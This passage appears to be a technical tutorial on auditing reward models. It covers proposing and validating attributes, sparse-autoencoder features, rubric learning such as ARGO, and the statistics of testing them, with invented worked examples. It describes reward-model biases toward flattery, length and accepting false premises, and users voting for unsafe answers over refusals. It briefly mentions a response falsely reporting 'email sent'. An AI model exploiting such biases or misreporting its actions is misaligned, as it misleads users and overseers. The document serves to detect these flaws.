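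$$R(x,y) - \bar{R}(x) = \sum_k w_k A_k(y) + \text{remainder}.$$

If length and lists account for most of the variation, the next direction would have to fit the remaining variation. The proposer would then read examples sorted by something else, and might notice a subtler preference. The drawback is that checking the descriptions takes many calls to a language model. Zhong and colleagues tried around 100 descriptions on a collection of 1,024 user queries, which took about 100,000 calls.

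### Writing an attribute that a validator can check

Suppose six responses to "How long should I boil an egg?" receive the invented rewards below.

| Response | Reward | Ends with an offer | Asks the reader a question | Describes the yolk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes gives a firm yolk. Would you like tips for peeling it? | 2.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Boil it for 7 minutes if you like a soft yolk. Shall I suggest a sauce? | 2.1 | yes | yes | yes |
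| Give it 9 minutes, and the yolk will be just set. Want a recipe for egg salad? | 1.8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ten minutes gives a firm yolk. | 0.6 | no | no | yes |
| Do you have a timer? Set it for 7 minutes. | 0.4 | no | yes | no |
| Boil it for 9 minutes. | 0.1 | no | no | no |

A proposer sees the top three as one group and the bottom three as another, and suggests three attributes:

- "ends with an offer of more help"
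- "is more engaging"
- "gives a time in minutes and describes the yolk"

The offer of help needs no revision. A validator can check for it by reading one response, and two careful readers would nearly always agree. All three high-reward responses have it and none of the others do.

D5's rewriting step would turn the comparison "is more engaging" into "is engaging", but readers would still disagree about which responses are engaging, and a validator might just mark the ones it would rate highly. The investigator should ask what in the texts gave that impression. Here the likely answer is "asks the reader a question", which is true of all three high-reward responses and one low-reward response.

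The last proposal joins two claims. "Gives a time in minutes" is true of all six responses, so it can't explain any difference between them. "Describes the yolk" is true of all three high-reward responses and one of the others. A validator that checked only the combined claim would have found the same pattern as for the yolk claim alone, and the investigator might have concluded that the reward model favors precise times.

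The reward gap is 1.7 for the offer, 1.3 for the question and 1.5 for the yolk. Six responses are too few to show which of the three matters, if any does. An irrelevant attribute found in three of the six responses would, by chance, be in exactly the three with the highest rewards 1 time in 20. All three attributes are worth testing on other prompts, although "describes the yolk" must first be made more general, for example "describes the result the reader can expect".

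Zhong and colleagues included several of these requirements in their 2024 prompt. It asks for descriptions of a single text that are easy to verify, and gives "is surprising" as one to avoid because people disagree about what is surprising. Each description must come with an explanation and an example, which can resolve borderline cases. For instance, the D5 team found it unclear whether "mentions people" is true of "I woke up this morning", which mentions only one person.

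Removing a comparison can also leave a threshold unstated. For example, D5's instructions turn "contain longer sentences than those from group B" into "contain long sentences". A description such as "averages more than 20 words per sentence" is better, and the proposer could write code to check it.

### What to show the proposer

Including more texts in each prompt helps the proposer find rare attributes. Suppose 10% of high-reward texts have some attribute, and the proposer notices it only if at least two high-reward texts in the same prompt have it. The chance that a prompt includes at least two such texts is 8% with five high-reward texts and 73% with 25. Dividing 50 high-reward texts between two prompts instead of ten raises the chance that at least one prompt includes two or more texts with the attribute from 57% to 93%.

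Prompts with few texts also produce more coincidences. If half of all texts have an attribute regardless of their reward, then with five texts per side, it will appear in at least three more high-reward texts than low-reward ones about 5% of the time. With 25 per side, a proportionally equal gap of at least 15 texts almost never happens.

Current models can read hundreds of short responses at once, but in a long prompt the proposer may describe only the broadest differences. Findeis and colleagues showed one pair at a time and got much more specific proposals, though many were probably true only of that pair. The validator can discard bad proposals but can't supply missing ones, so it seems sensible to run some prompts with many responses and some with a single pair.

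In D5, Zhong and colleagues chose texts so that no word was much more common on one side than on the other, to stop the proposer from reporting differences that a simple word count could find. In a reward model audit, this rule would hide much of the evidence for a habit like ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. An investigator should leave the word frequencies unbalanced or count the words separately.

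The proposer's prompt can show only which group each text belongs to, or it can include the scores. The 2022 system and D5 showed groups, while the 2024 method showed a list sorted from lowest to highest score, with the numbers. With scores, the proposer can see that a gap of 4 points deserves more attention than a gap of 0.1. The scores, like the cutoffs for the groups, should be relative to other responses to the same prompt.

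Investigators must also decide whether to tell the model that they are looking for flaws. Findeis and colleagues found that a single prompt rarely produced both flattering and unflattering rules, so they used two. One asked neutrally why a person had chosen a response. The other claimed that the person had been trying to pick bad responses, and asked for rules that would find them. On AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, the best list of rules included both "provides detailed information and context" and "includes redundant information". Both rules could describe the same long answers, and the model might have proposed only the first if it had been given only the neutral prompt.

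Prompts that ask for flaws tend to produce judgments, such as "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". A validator given that wording has to decide both whether the response is long and whether it is too long. For the test, the investigator should reduce it to something like "has more than 300 words" and decide later whether the length is a fault.

### Merging duplicates and varying the survivors

Running many prompts produces many near-copies of the same description, and each takes as much work to test as a new idea. From one set of airline reviews, D5 proposed "mentions the rude and unprofessional attitude of the staff" and then proposed the same complaint again in slightly different words. When VibeCheck compared ChatGPT with human writers, three of its ten main findings were versions of the same one, that ChatGPT's answers were longer and more detailed.

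Findeis and colleagues embed each rule, group rules with similar embeddings and keep one at random from each group. They warn against making too few groups, because that may discard a good rule before anyone tests it. Embeddings can also place opposites close together, since "uses formal language" and "avoids formal language" share most of their words. It is safer to have a person or a language model review each group and keep the wording that is easiest to check. Attributes that merely tend to occur together, like the offers and questions in the egg example, should stay separate, because rewriting the responses may show that only one of them affects the reward.

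After a first check on the discovery data, the investigator can ask for variations on the proposals that did well. "Ends with an offer of more help" might lead to "ends with a question", "suggests a specific next topic" and "expresses willingness to help anywhere in the response". If the version about questions does just as well, the offer may be incidental. Wang and colleagues repeat such rounds as an evolutionary search, and He and colleagues train the proposer on feedback from the reward model. VibeCheck instead bases each new round on cases where the surviving proposals fail, and reports little further improvement after three to five rounds.

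### Reciting known biases and missing unseen ones

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about reward models, so a proposer asked what a reward model favors can answer "length", "flattery" or "confidence" without looking at the texts. That answer may well be right, since Fein and colleagues found biases of all three kinds in leading reward models.

Differences that a language model proposes without reading the answers can also do well in tests. Dunlap and colleagues had GPT-4o list ten common ways in which language models' outputs differ, as a baseline for VibeCheck. Predictions of which model wrote an answer were right 72% of the time using this generic list, compared with 69% using the differences VibeCheck proposed in its first round of reading answers. VibeCheck became more accurate than the list only in later rounds. The list predicted which answer users preferred about as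 well as VibeCheck did.

Findeis and colleagues tested whether the principles a language model proposes come from the preference data or from the model's existing standards of quality. They made a copy of the AlpacaEval preferences with every choice reversed and compared two systems, both using GPT-4o. One system wrote principles for each pair without being shown which response the person had chosen, so it could use only the model's existing standards. Their own system derived its principles from the recorded choices.

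| | Agreement with original choices | Agreement with reversed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Principles written without seeing the choices | 69% | 30% |
| Principles derived from the choices | 68% | 66% |

The two systems are indistinguishable on the original data, but the reversal shows which one was not using the choices. An investigator can run the same check by reversing the rewards shown to the proposer. If the proposer still describes the high-scoring group as more detailed and polite, it is probably repeating a stock description instead of using the rewards.

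Recited proposals can be true, and the true ones deserve confirmation, but they take up places on the list and make the search look more thorough than it was. Zhong and colleagues rated D5's proposals for novelty by asking whether someone could have thought of them in five minutes without seeing the texts. To reduce recited proposals, an investigator can have the model list its guesses before it reads anything, test those separately, and then tell the proposer to look for something else. In one version of their prompt, Findeis and colleagues similarly forbade generic rules such as "select the more useful sample".

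A proposer can't report a difference it hasn't seen or can't recognize, whatever its instructions. In the comparison of ChatGPT with human writers, VibeCheck recovered most of the differences that 200 human annotators had noticed. It missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts, which a reader can't distinguish from real ones without already knowing the truth. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this miss to a weakness of the proposer, which was itself a GPT model.

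The proposer can also miss a rare habit because its prompt contains too few examples to show a pattern. If 1% of high-reward responses mention a goblin, a prompt with 25 of them has less than a 3% chance of including two or more that do. Even with ten such prompts, each containing new responses, the chance that at least one includes two or more is only 23%. Finding a habit this rare requires either many prompts or a way to scan the whole collection before the proposer reads any of it.

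## Starting from learned features or a whole rubric

An investigator can scan a whole collection by having a computer measure numerical features of every response and select those that predict the reward. The language model then only has to describe a few features in words. The investigator can also search for a whole rubric instead of separate attributes. A rubric here is a set of grading instructions that leads a language model to make the same choices as the reward model.

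### HypotheSAEs, step by step

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a system that finds what in a text predicts an outcome, such as whether a headline gets clicks. In a reward model audit, the texts would be responses and the outcome would be the reward.

The system first converts each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to a concept a person could name.

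It then trains a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses each embedding $e$ as a list of feature values $z$ and rebuilds the embedding from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to bring the rebuilt embedding $\hat{e}$ close to $e$, without using the rewards. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. Since each text can use only a few features, a feature helps most if it represents something many texts share. For "Ten minutes gives a firm yolk. Would you like tips for peeling it?", the nonzero features might correspond to cooking, exact times and offers of help.

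Next, the system selects features with Lasso, a form of regression that gives most of them a weight of exactly zero:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1.$$

Here $y$ lists the outcomes of all $N$ texts, $Z$ holds their feature values and $\beta$ holds the weights. A larger penalty $\lambda$ leaves fewer features with nonzero weights, and the system adjusts $\lambda$ until the number of these features equals the number of hypotheses the investigator wants. In an audit, the investigator should first subtract each prompt's average from both the rewards and the feature values. Xu and colleagues built their adjustment for covariates into the same step.

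Finally, GPT-4o reads ten texts in which a selected feature is strong and ten in which it is weak, and describes how the first ten differ. It does this three times. A smaller model then checks 200 texts against each description, and the system keeps the description that best matches the feature.

### How much a description can lose

The regression selects a feature, but the investigator will report and test its description, which matches the feature only approximately. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much predictive power this can cost. Let $S(\text{feature})$ be the absolute difference in average outcome between texts where the feature is active and texts where it isn't, and let $S(\text{description})$ be the same difference between texts that fit the description and texts that don't. If the outcome always lies between 0 and 1, then

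$$S(\text{description}) \ge S(\text{feature}) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min\big(P(\text{no fit}),\, P(\text{inactive})\big)}.$$

Recall is the share of feature-activating texts that fit the description, and precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature. The denominator is the share of texts that don't fit the description or the share in which the feature is inactive, whichever is smaller.

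Suppose a feature separates outcomes by 0.30, its description has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.85, and the denominator is 0.95. Then $\delta = 0.15 / 0.95 \approx 0.16$, so the description must separate outcomes by at least 0.30 − 0.16, or about 0.14. This is a worst case, and the actual separation could well be close to 0.30. With a precision of 0.70, $\delta$ would be about 0.32, and the bound would no longer guarantee any separation.

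Rewards don't lie between 0 and 1, so an investigator has to rescale them before using the bound. If they span 20 points, a $\delta$ of 0.16 corresponds to 3.2 points, which is larger than most reward gaps investigators hope to find. To avoid this problem, the investigator can replace each reward with its rank among responses to the same prompt, scaled from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.

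Precision is also easy to overestimate. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of texts, and its description fits 90% of those and 5% of the others. Precision would be 95% in a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, but only 49% in the whole collection, where inactive texts are much more common. HypotheSAEs scores its descriptions on equal numbers of texts with strong and weak feature values, so those scores can't be used directly in the formula. They are good enough for choosing between descriptions, but the investigator still has to measure the description's own reward gap on held-out data.

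Movva and colleagues ran such a test on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, with 20 hypotheses for each dataset. When all 20 were in the same regression, 45 of the 60 hypotheses significantly helped predict the outcome on held-out texts. The best of three other methods, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2024, produced 24 such hypotheses.

HypoGeniC, another method, has a language model propose hypotheses from labeled examples. It predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but with hypotheses like "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates a low rating. HypotheSAEs found mentions of food poisoning, aggressive staff and dishonest business practices. A reward model audit that reports "is a helpful answer" similarly comes close to restating a high reward.

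### Features of the difference between two responses

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues adapted this method to preference pairs by training the sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two responses' embeddings. If both responses are about boiling eggs, subtracting one embedding from the other cancels most of the cooking content they share. What remains reflects how the responses differ, such as whether one ends with an offer of help.

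They use 32 features, of which about four are nonzero for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of the attribute and negative when the second does. They dropped the ReLU step to allow negative values, because with ReLU the network learned two features for the same attribute, one for each direction.

GPT-5 proposes descriptions of each feature from five response pairs for which the feature has large values. To check whether a description matches its feature, GPT-5-mini reads 300 held-out pairs and marks which response fits the description better, with 1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers drop a feature if this correlation is not statistically significant after a correction for testing many features.

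On average across seven datasets, 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features passed. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, only 4.9 passed. The autoencoder's main advantage is therefore that language models can describe its features.

The last step estimates how each feature relates to the annotators' choices:

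$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, $z_j$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ matters because a feature such as "gives detailed examples" would otherwise get credit for the length of the answers. The researchers convert the results into changes in win rate, some of which are large:

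| Dataset | Attribute | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

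The researchers read the LMArena pairs with the largest values for the refusal feature. Typically, one response had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly chose the response that hadn't refused. This would concern anyone training a reward model on these votes, but the feature identifies the pairs responsible, so a developer can relabel them.

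To check whether the features reflect people's actual reasons, the researchers used 5,000 explanations that Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. A language model judged that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four most active features for that pair of responses, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. The high rate for random features suggests that the matching was lenient, but the difference is still substantial.

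The team used AUC to measure how much of the preference the features capture. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair in which the first response won gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen pair in which it lost, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. The gap was small on LMArena (0.700 versus 0.716) but large on HH-RLHF (0.587 versus 0.789), where the reward model learned a good deal that the features leave out.

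### Replacing human choices with rewards

All of these results explain human choices. To explain a reward model, the investigator can keep the same features, since human choices played no part in training the autoencoder, and predict the difference in reward:

$$R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_2) = \alpha + \sum_j \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell + \text{remainder}.$$

The weights are now in reward points, and a decisive win counts more than a narrow one. No method could predict human choices perfectly, because people disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. But a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so any prediction error comes from something the features or the regression missed.

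Length also needs different treatment. The researchers control for it because they already know that people tend to prefer longer answers. In an audit, the investigator wants to find any preference for length, and its direction varies between reward models, so $\gamma$ belongs in the list of findings. The regression is also worth running without $\ell$.

Using a reward model's scores doesn't remove confounding. Movva and colleagues caution that their features may not have caused the choices, and add that a model can learn to use a feature whether or not it did. Causation is easier to test with a reward model, because an investigator can edit responses and score as many versions as needed.

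Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* how easily features can suggest the wrong explanation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activations of a language model processing 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning texts from reinforcement learning. Some features separated the two groups cleanly. One responded to symbolic mathematics and another to words like "formula" and "remember", so it would be natural to conclude, wrongly, that the reward favored careful reasoning.

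Most of the separation, however, came from whether the text was finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only length, the boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section reached an AUC of 0.70, although this varied widely between test splits. One that used word and phrase frequencies reached about 0.83. The clean separation was also partly circular, because the researchers chose features that separated the groups and then measured the separation on the same texts. Running a few crude predictors like these first takes little work and shows how much is left for subtler features to explain.

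### What moves a language-model judge

A language model used as a judge is closer to a reward model than human annotators are, because one judge can label every dataset. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the responses in 27,734 pairs. The paper compares five ways of extracting 32 features. Three start from differences between embeddings. The other two train a neural network to predict the judge's choices from the prompt and both responses, then extract features from inside that network.

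| Method | Features with a verified description, of 32 | AUC across the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on embedding differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on embedding differences | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, then Lasso | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Trained network, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Trained network, then sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The features that predict the judges well are mostly ones nobody could describe. Noise in the judges' choices can't explain the low AUC of the describable features, because the trained networks predicted the same choices much better. The networks could use the prompt and combine features in more complicated ways, and probably both helped. A list of 18 well-described features may therefore omit much of what drives a judge's choices, and the same is probably true of a reward model.

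The describable features still revealed differences between judges and people. Responses that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests did about six percentage points worse with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 than with human annotators. All three judges favored concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to favor the opposite. Such differences matter when a judge decides whether a reward model's preference is a bias. Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its verdicts on attributes related to refusing might not match those of most people.

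Wedgwood and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1 with Reddit users on legal advice. GPT-5.1 strongly disfavored answers that pointed to outside resources, which users rated highly, and it favored suggestions to file lawsuits or install surveillance equipment less than users did. But GPT-5.1 agreed with the users only about 30% of the time across the legal and academic questions. Chance agreement would be 50%, so either their preferences are nearly opposite or something is wrong with the labels. The findings on legal advice need confirmation on other data.

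### A ready-made dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder with 32 features can describe only broad differences. When Movva and colleagues used 128 features on Community Alignment, the number that were distinct and well described rose from 24 to 72, although these were a smaller share of the total. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger autoencoder that the company Goodfire had already trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B. It comes with descriptions of 61,521 features.

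In their method, Llama processes each text, and a feature counts as present if it is active on more than one token. The researchers subtract each feature's frequency in one collection from its frequency in the other. A language model writes new descriptions for the 200 features with the largest differences and summarizes those descriptions as hypotheses. Another model then checks the hypotheses against the texts.

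Because this method examines individual words, it can find habits that barely affect the overall meaning of a response. The researchers compared Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-Next, a version trained further on images, and found that LLaVA-Next sometimes inserted nonsensical phrases containing "nobody" or "everybody". The share of responses with these phrases was 8.6 percentage points higher for LLaVA-Next than for Vicuna-7B. The phrases closely resemble ChatGPT's goblins, and the method found them without anyone suggesting the words in advance.

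Ready-made descriptions can mislead, however. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the project by Nick and Lily, reports a test in which a language model rewrote responses to sound more organized. The third-largest difference between the original and rewritten responses was a feature labeled "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms". The rewritten responses were presumably not about Qt, a software toolkit. The feature may have been responding to the letter Q in question-and-answer headings, since the top two differences both concerned that format. An investigator should look at the texts where a feature is active before trusting its label.

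### Learning a whole rubric

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI named ARGO. Instead of finding attributes one at a time, it searches for a rubric that makes a judge model reproduce the reward model's preferences:

$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; E_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x),\; P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big].$$

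The two probabilities are the chances that the reward model and the judge each assign to the first response being better. If the reward model assigns 73% and the judge assigns 60%, the KL divergence is 0.04. If the judge assigns 40% instead, it is 0.22. If the reward model assigns 51% and the judge 49%, they disagree about which response is better, but the divergence is less than 0.001. The divergence therefore penalizes a rubric only slightly for reversing near-ties and much more for getting clear preferences wrong.

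ARGO uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write these rubrics. This writer model produces a batch of candidates, and a fixed judge model applies each one to a set of response pairs. A rubric scores higher the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's, and training makes the writer model more likely to produce rubrics like those that score well. Before the next round, the system also revises the writer model's prompt based on which attempts worked.

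Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models, one that had learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users and one that had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. In the rubric for the general population, relevance and concrete deliverables came before accuracy, and deliverables were "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Its list of biases included accepting the user's premise, an affirming and confident tone, and a dislike of refusals to guess. The rubric for the experts favored direct answers without menus of options, short refusals, and honesty about what the responding model had done, so a false "email sent" would count against a response.

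The two populations judged different responses to different prompts, and Sodhi and colleagues note that the rubrics reflect those differences as well as the populations' preferences. The rubrics alone therefore don't establish that ordinary users like flattery and experts like rigor. Having both reward models score the same pairs would separate the effect of preferences from the effect of the data.

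A third reward model, trained on human judgments of how web pages look, scored a page with broken buttons higher than a working one because the broken page had a better layout. The rubric ARGO learned for this model ranks content, layout and typography above usability.

For the general population, Sodhi and colleagues also learned rubrics directly from people's choices. These were about 64% accurate, compared with about 76% for rubrics learned from the reward model's preferences. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices, which makes its preferences easier to describe. They do not say whether they tested both kinds of rubric on the same labels. If they tested each rubric on the type of labels it was learned from, part of the difference would arise because individual choices are harder to predict.

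*Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes another way to get a single rubric from preference data. The method alternates between drawing detailed criteria from individual examples and compressing them into a small core set. The criteria can keep details from those examples, so the judge has concrete cases to compare against.

### Why an accurate rubric can give the wrong reasons

Suppose a reward model always prefers the longer of two answers, and in 80 of 100 pairs the longer answer also has more examples. A judge following the rubric "prefer the answer with more examples" would agree with the reward model 80% of the time, more than ARGO's 76%, even though examples have no effect on the reward. A developer who believed the rubric might try to fix the reward model by collecting better data about examples, but a policy trained against the reward model would still learn to pad its answers. Only the other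 20 pairs distinguish the two explanations, and the rubric writer may not notice so few.

The judge's choices also depend on standards that aren't in the rubric. If the rubric said only "choose the better response", a capable judge would probably still agree with most reward models well over half the time. Sodhi and colleagues do not report how often their judge agreed with the reward model without a rubric, so we can't tell how much of the 76% comes from the rubric's wording. An investigator can measure this by running the judge with an empty rubric, then removing one line at a time from the full rubric. If removing a line doesn't change the accuracy, the line may still be true, but the accuracy is no evidence for it.

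Training also favors rubrics that the judge can apply reliably. ARGO's early rubrics for the expert population included rules that overrode the rest of the score, such as capping the overall score at 3 for an invented citation. These rules were easy to misapply, and later rubrics, which mostly omitted them, predicted the reward model better. This improvement shows only that the judge made better use of simpler instructions, so the reward model itself might still treat an invented citation that way.

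A rubric is therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses. For example, "Taking the user's premise as valid" can become "accepts a false claim in the prompt without correcting it". A validator can check for this in a single response, and a rewriter can add or remove it.

### Cost and coverage

Feature methods are cheap because the language model describes a few features instead of reading every text. On 114,000 speeches from Congress, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 at early-2025 prices. HypoGeniC cost $11.02 and the 2024 method by Zhong and colleagues cost $69.92, though both used only 20,000 of the speeches. Features can also be reused across comparisons. To compare three models with a set of others, Nick and Lily used 3.5 million tokens with features and 25.3 million with a language model that reread the responses for each comparison.

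Learning a rubric is likely to cost much more, because each candidate rubric must be judged separately. With 1,000 training steps, ten rubrics per step and 100 pairs per rubric, the judge would make a million comparisons. These numbers are illustrative, since Sodhi and colleagues give no costs. A developer already paying to train large models could probably afford that many comparisons.

Methods that use fewer resources don't necessarily find fewer preferences. Movva and colleagues compared their features with the principles that Inverse Constitutional AI derives from individual pairs, taking the top ten from each method on five datasets. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers and for headings and lists. When they put both sets into the same regressions, 34 features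 and 21 principles remained significant, so each method found preferences that the other missed. The principles were generally broader, such as answering "with creativity and clarity". Jiang and colleagues noticed a similar contrast. Features pointed to habits like asking a clarifying question, while language models pointed to qualities like flawed reasoning.

Features learned from embeddings can only identify preferences that the embeddings represent. Text embeddings probably carry little information about whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their datasets. Their features also don't account for the prompt, so they would miss a reward model's preference for jokes in reply to casual chat but not in reply to medical questions. ARGO's judge is given the prompt and may detect a wrong answer, but ARGO learns only one rubric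 for each domain, which can be too coarse when preferences vary within a domain.

The goblins would be hard for most of these methods to find. One mention in a long response would barely change its embedding, so an autoencoder trained on whole-text embeddings would probably have no feature for it. Adding the goblins to a rubric would barely improve its accuracy, because a habit that decides 1% of pairs can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point. A large dictionary of word-level features is more likely to find them, if it contains a suitable feature and that feature is active often enough to rank among the largest differences. For single words, an ordinary word count takes even less compute.

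## Scoring a proposed difference on texts the proposer has not seen

An investigator tests a hypothesis the same way whether it came from a proposer, a learned feature or a line in a rubric. They fix its wording, have a validator mark which held-out responses have the attribute, and measure how the marks relate to the rewards. The arithmetic is short, but it is harder to choose which responses to compare and to deal with the validator's mistakes, which can hide a real difference or create a false one.

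### Fixing the wording and hiding the rewards

Before opening the held-out data, the investigator should settle the wording of the attribute, the validator model, its prompt and a rule for borderline cases. Wang and colleagues define an attribute as a description and a classifier that labels any text yes or no. By that definition, changing the validator changes the attribute, even if the description stays the same.

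These choices can create or reverse a result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 language models to relabel texts from 21 published social science datasets, with five to seven prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. Where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94% of cases. Where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination significantly reversed it in 68% of cases. An investigator who tries several validator prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result could therefore often "confirm" a difference that human labels don't support.

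The validator then marks whether each response has the attribute, without seeing the response's reward. A language model that is shown a high reward may be more likely to find good qualities in the response. For the same reason, the validator should read the responses one at a time and in random order. It also needs the user's prompt for some attributes, such as "accepts a false claim in the prompt".

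### Four ways to measure a difference

The difference in presence rates is the share of high-reward responses that have the attribute minus the share of low-reward responses that have it. An investigator can compute it from two groups of texts without scores, and a result like "30% against 20%" is easy to understand. But the difference is always small for a rare attribute. If 1% of all responses mention a goblin, at most 4% of the top quarter can mention one, so the difference can't exceed 4 percentage points however strongly the reward model favors goblins.

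The reward gap has no such ceiling, because it compares the average rewards of responses with and without the attribute. It also uses the full scores, so it is usually the best choice when the investigator has them. But reward models score on different scales, so to compare models, the investigator can divide the gap by the standard deviation of the rewards among responses to the same prompt.

To get a win rate, the investigator takes pairs of responses to the same prompt in which only one has the attribute, and counts how often that one scores higher. A rate of 50% means no association. A single extreme score can't distort the win rate, and the investigator can compare it directly with human choices. But it can make a trivial preference look overwhelming, because a 0.01-point difference counts the same as a 5-point difference.

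A regression can separate the attribute from length:

$$R(x,y) - \bar{R}(x) = \beta\,[A(y) - \bar{A}(x)] + \gamma\,[\ell(y) - \bar{\ell}(x)] + \text{remainder},$$

where $\ell$ is the word count and the bars denote averages over the responses to prompt $x$. The coefficient $\beta$ estimates the reward gap between responses to the same prompt that are equally long. For human choices, Movva and colleagues report the corresponding change in predicted win rate, averaged over the dataset, when a feature goes from negative to positive and length stays the same.

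Holding length constant makes sense for an attribute that tends to occur in long answers, such as a formal tone, but is less suitable for one that consists of extra text. If a closing offer of help takes ten words, $\beta$ compares an answer that ends with the offer to one that uses those ten words for something else. $\beta$ therefore excludes any reward the offer adds by making the answer longer, which is another reason to run the regression without the length term as well.

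### Testing pairs that share a prompt

Suppose eight held-out prompts each have one response that ends with an offer of help and one that does not. The rewards below are invented.

| Prompt | With the offer | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil an egg | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Fix a Python error | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Plan a weekend in Rome | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Write a birthday poem | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
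| Explain inflation | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Suggest a film | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Remove a wine stain | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Chat about the weather | −2.4 | −3.1 | 0.7 |

The average difference is 0.4 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the standard error of their average is $0.33/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.12$. With eight pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors each way, from 0.12 to 0.68.

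An investigator who compared the two columns as separate groups instead of pairs would get the same average difference, but with an interval from −3.3 to 4.1. Rewards vary much more between prompts than within them, and subtracting within each pair removes the variation between prompts.

The interval for the reward gap gives a better idea of the size of the preference than the win rate does. The win rate is 7 out of 8, or 88%, but under Bradley–Terry a reward gap of 0.4 points corresponds to only a 60% chance that a person would prefer the response with the offer.

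### Why more responses are not always more evidence

Suppose the investigator copies each of the eight pairs ten times. The usual formula, applied to 80 pairs, gives an interval from 0.33 to 0.47, although the investigator has learned nothing new. Sampling ten pairs of fresh responses to each prompt is better than copying but has some of the same problem, because the differences for one prompt tend to resemble each other. For example, an offer of help may suit every answer about Rome and no birthday poem.

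If each prompt contributes $m$ pairs, and the differences from the same prompt have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what the formula for independent pairs gives. With ten pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large, so the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide. Reusing responses across pairs makes the number of pairs even more misleading. Four responses with an attribute and four without can form 16 pairs, but these contain only eight responses to one prompt.

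The simplest solution is to average the differences for each prompt and treat each prompt as one observation. Clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups, do much the same in a regression. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drew 200 ratings from a language model for each short scenario, so it clustered the errors by scenario instead of counting each rating as independent evidence. Prompts that describe nearly the same situation should be treated as one group.

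### Validator errors that shrink or invent a difference

So far the marks have been correct. A validator's sensitivity is the share of texts with the attribute that it marks as having it, and its specificity is the share of texts without the attribute that it marks as lacking it. If the true presence rate is $p$, the validator will report

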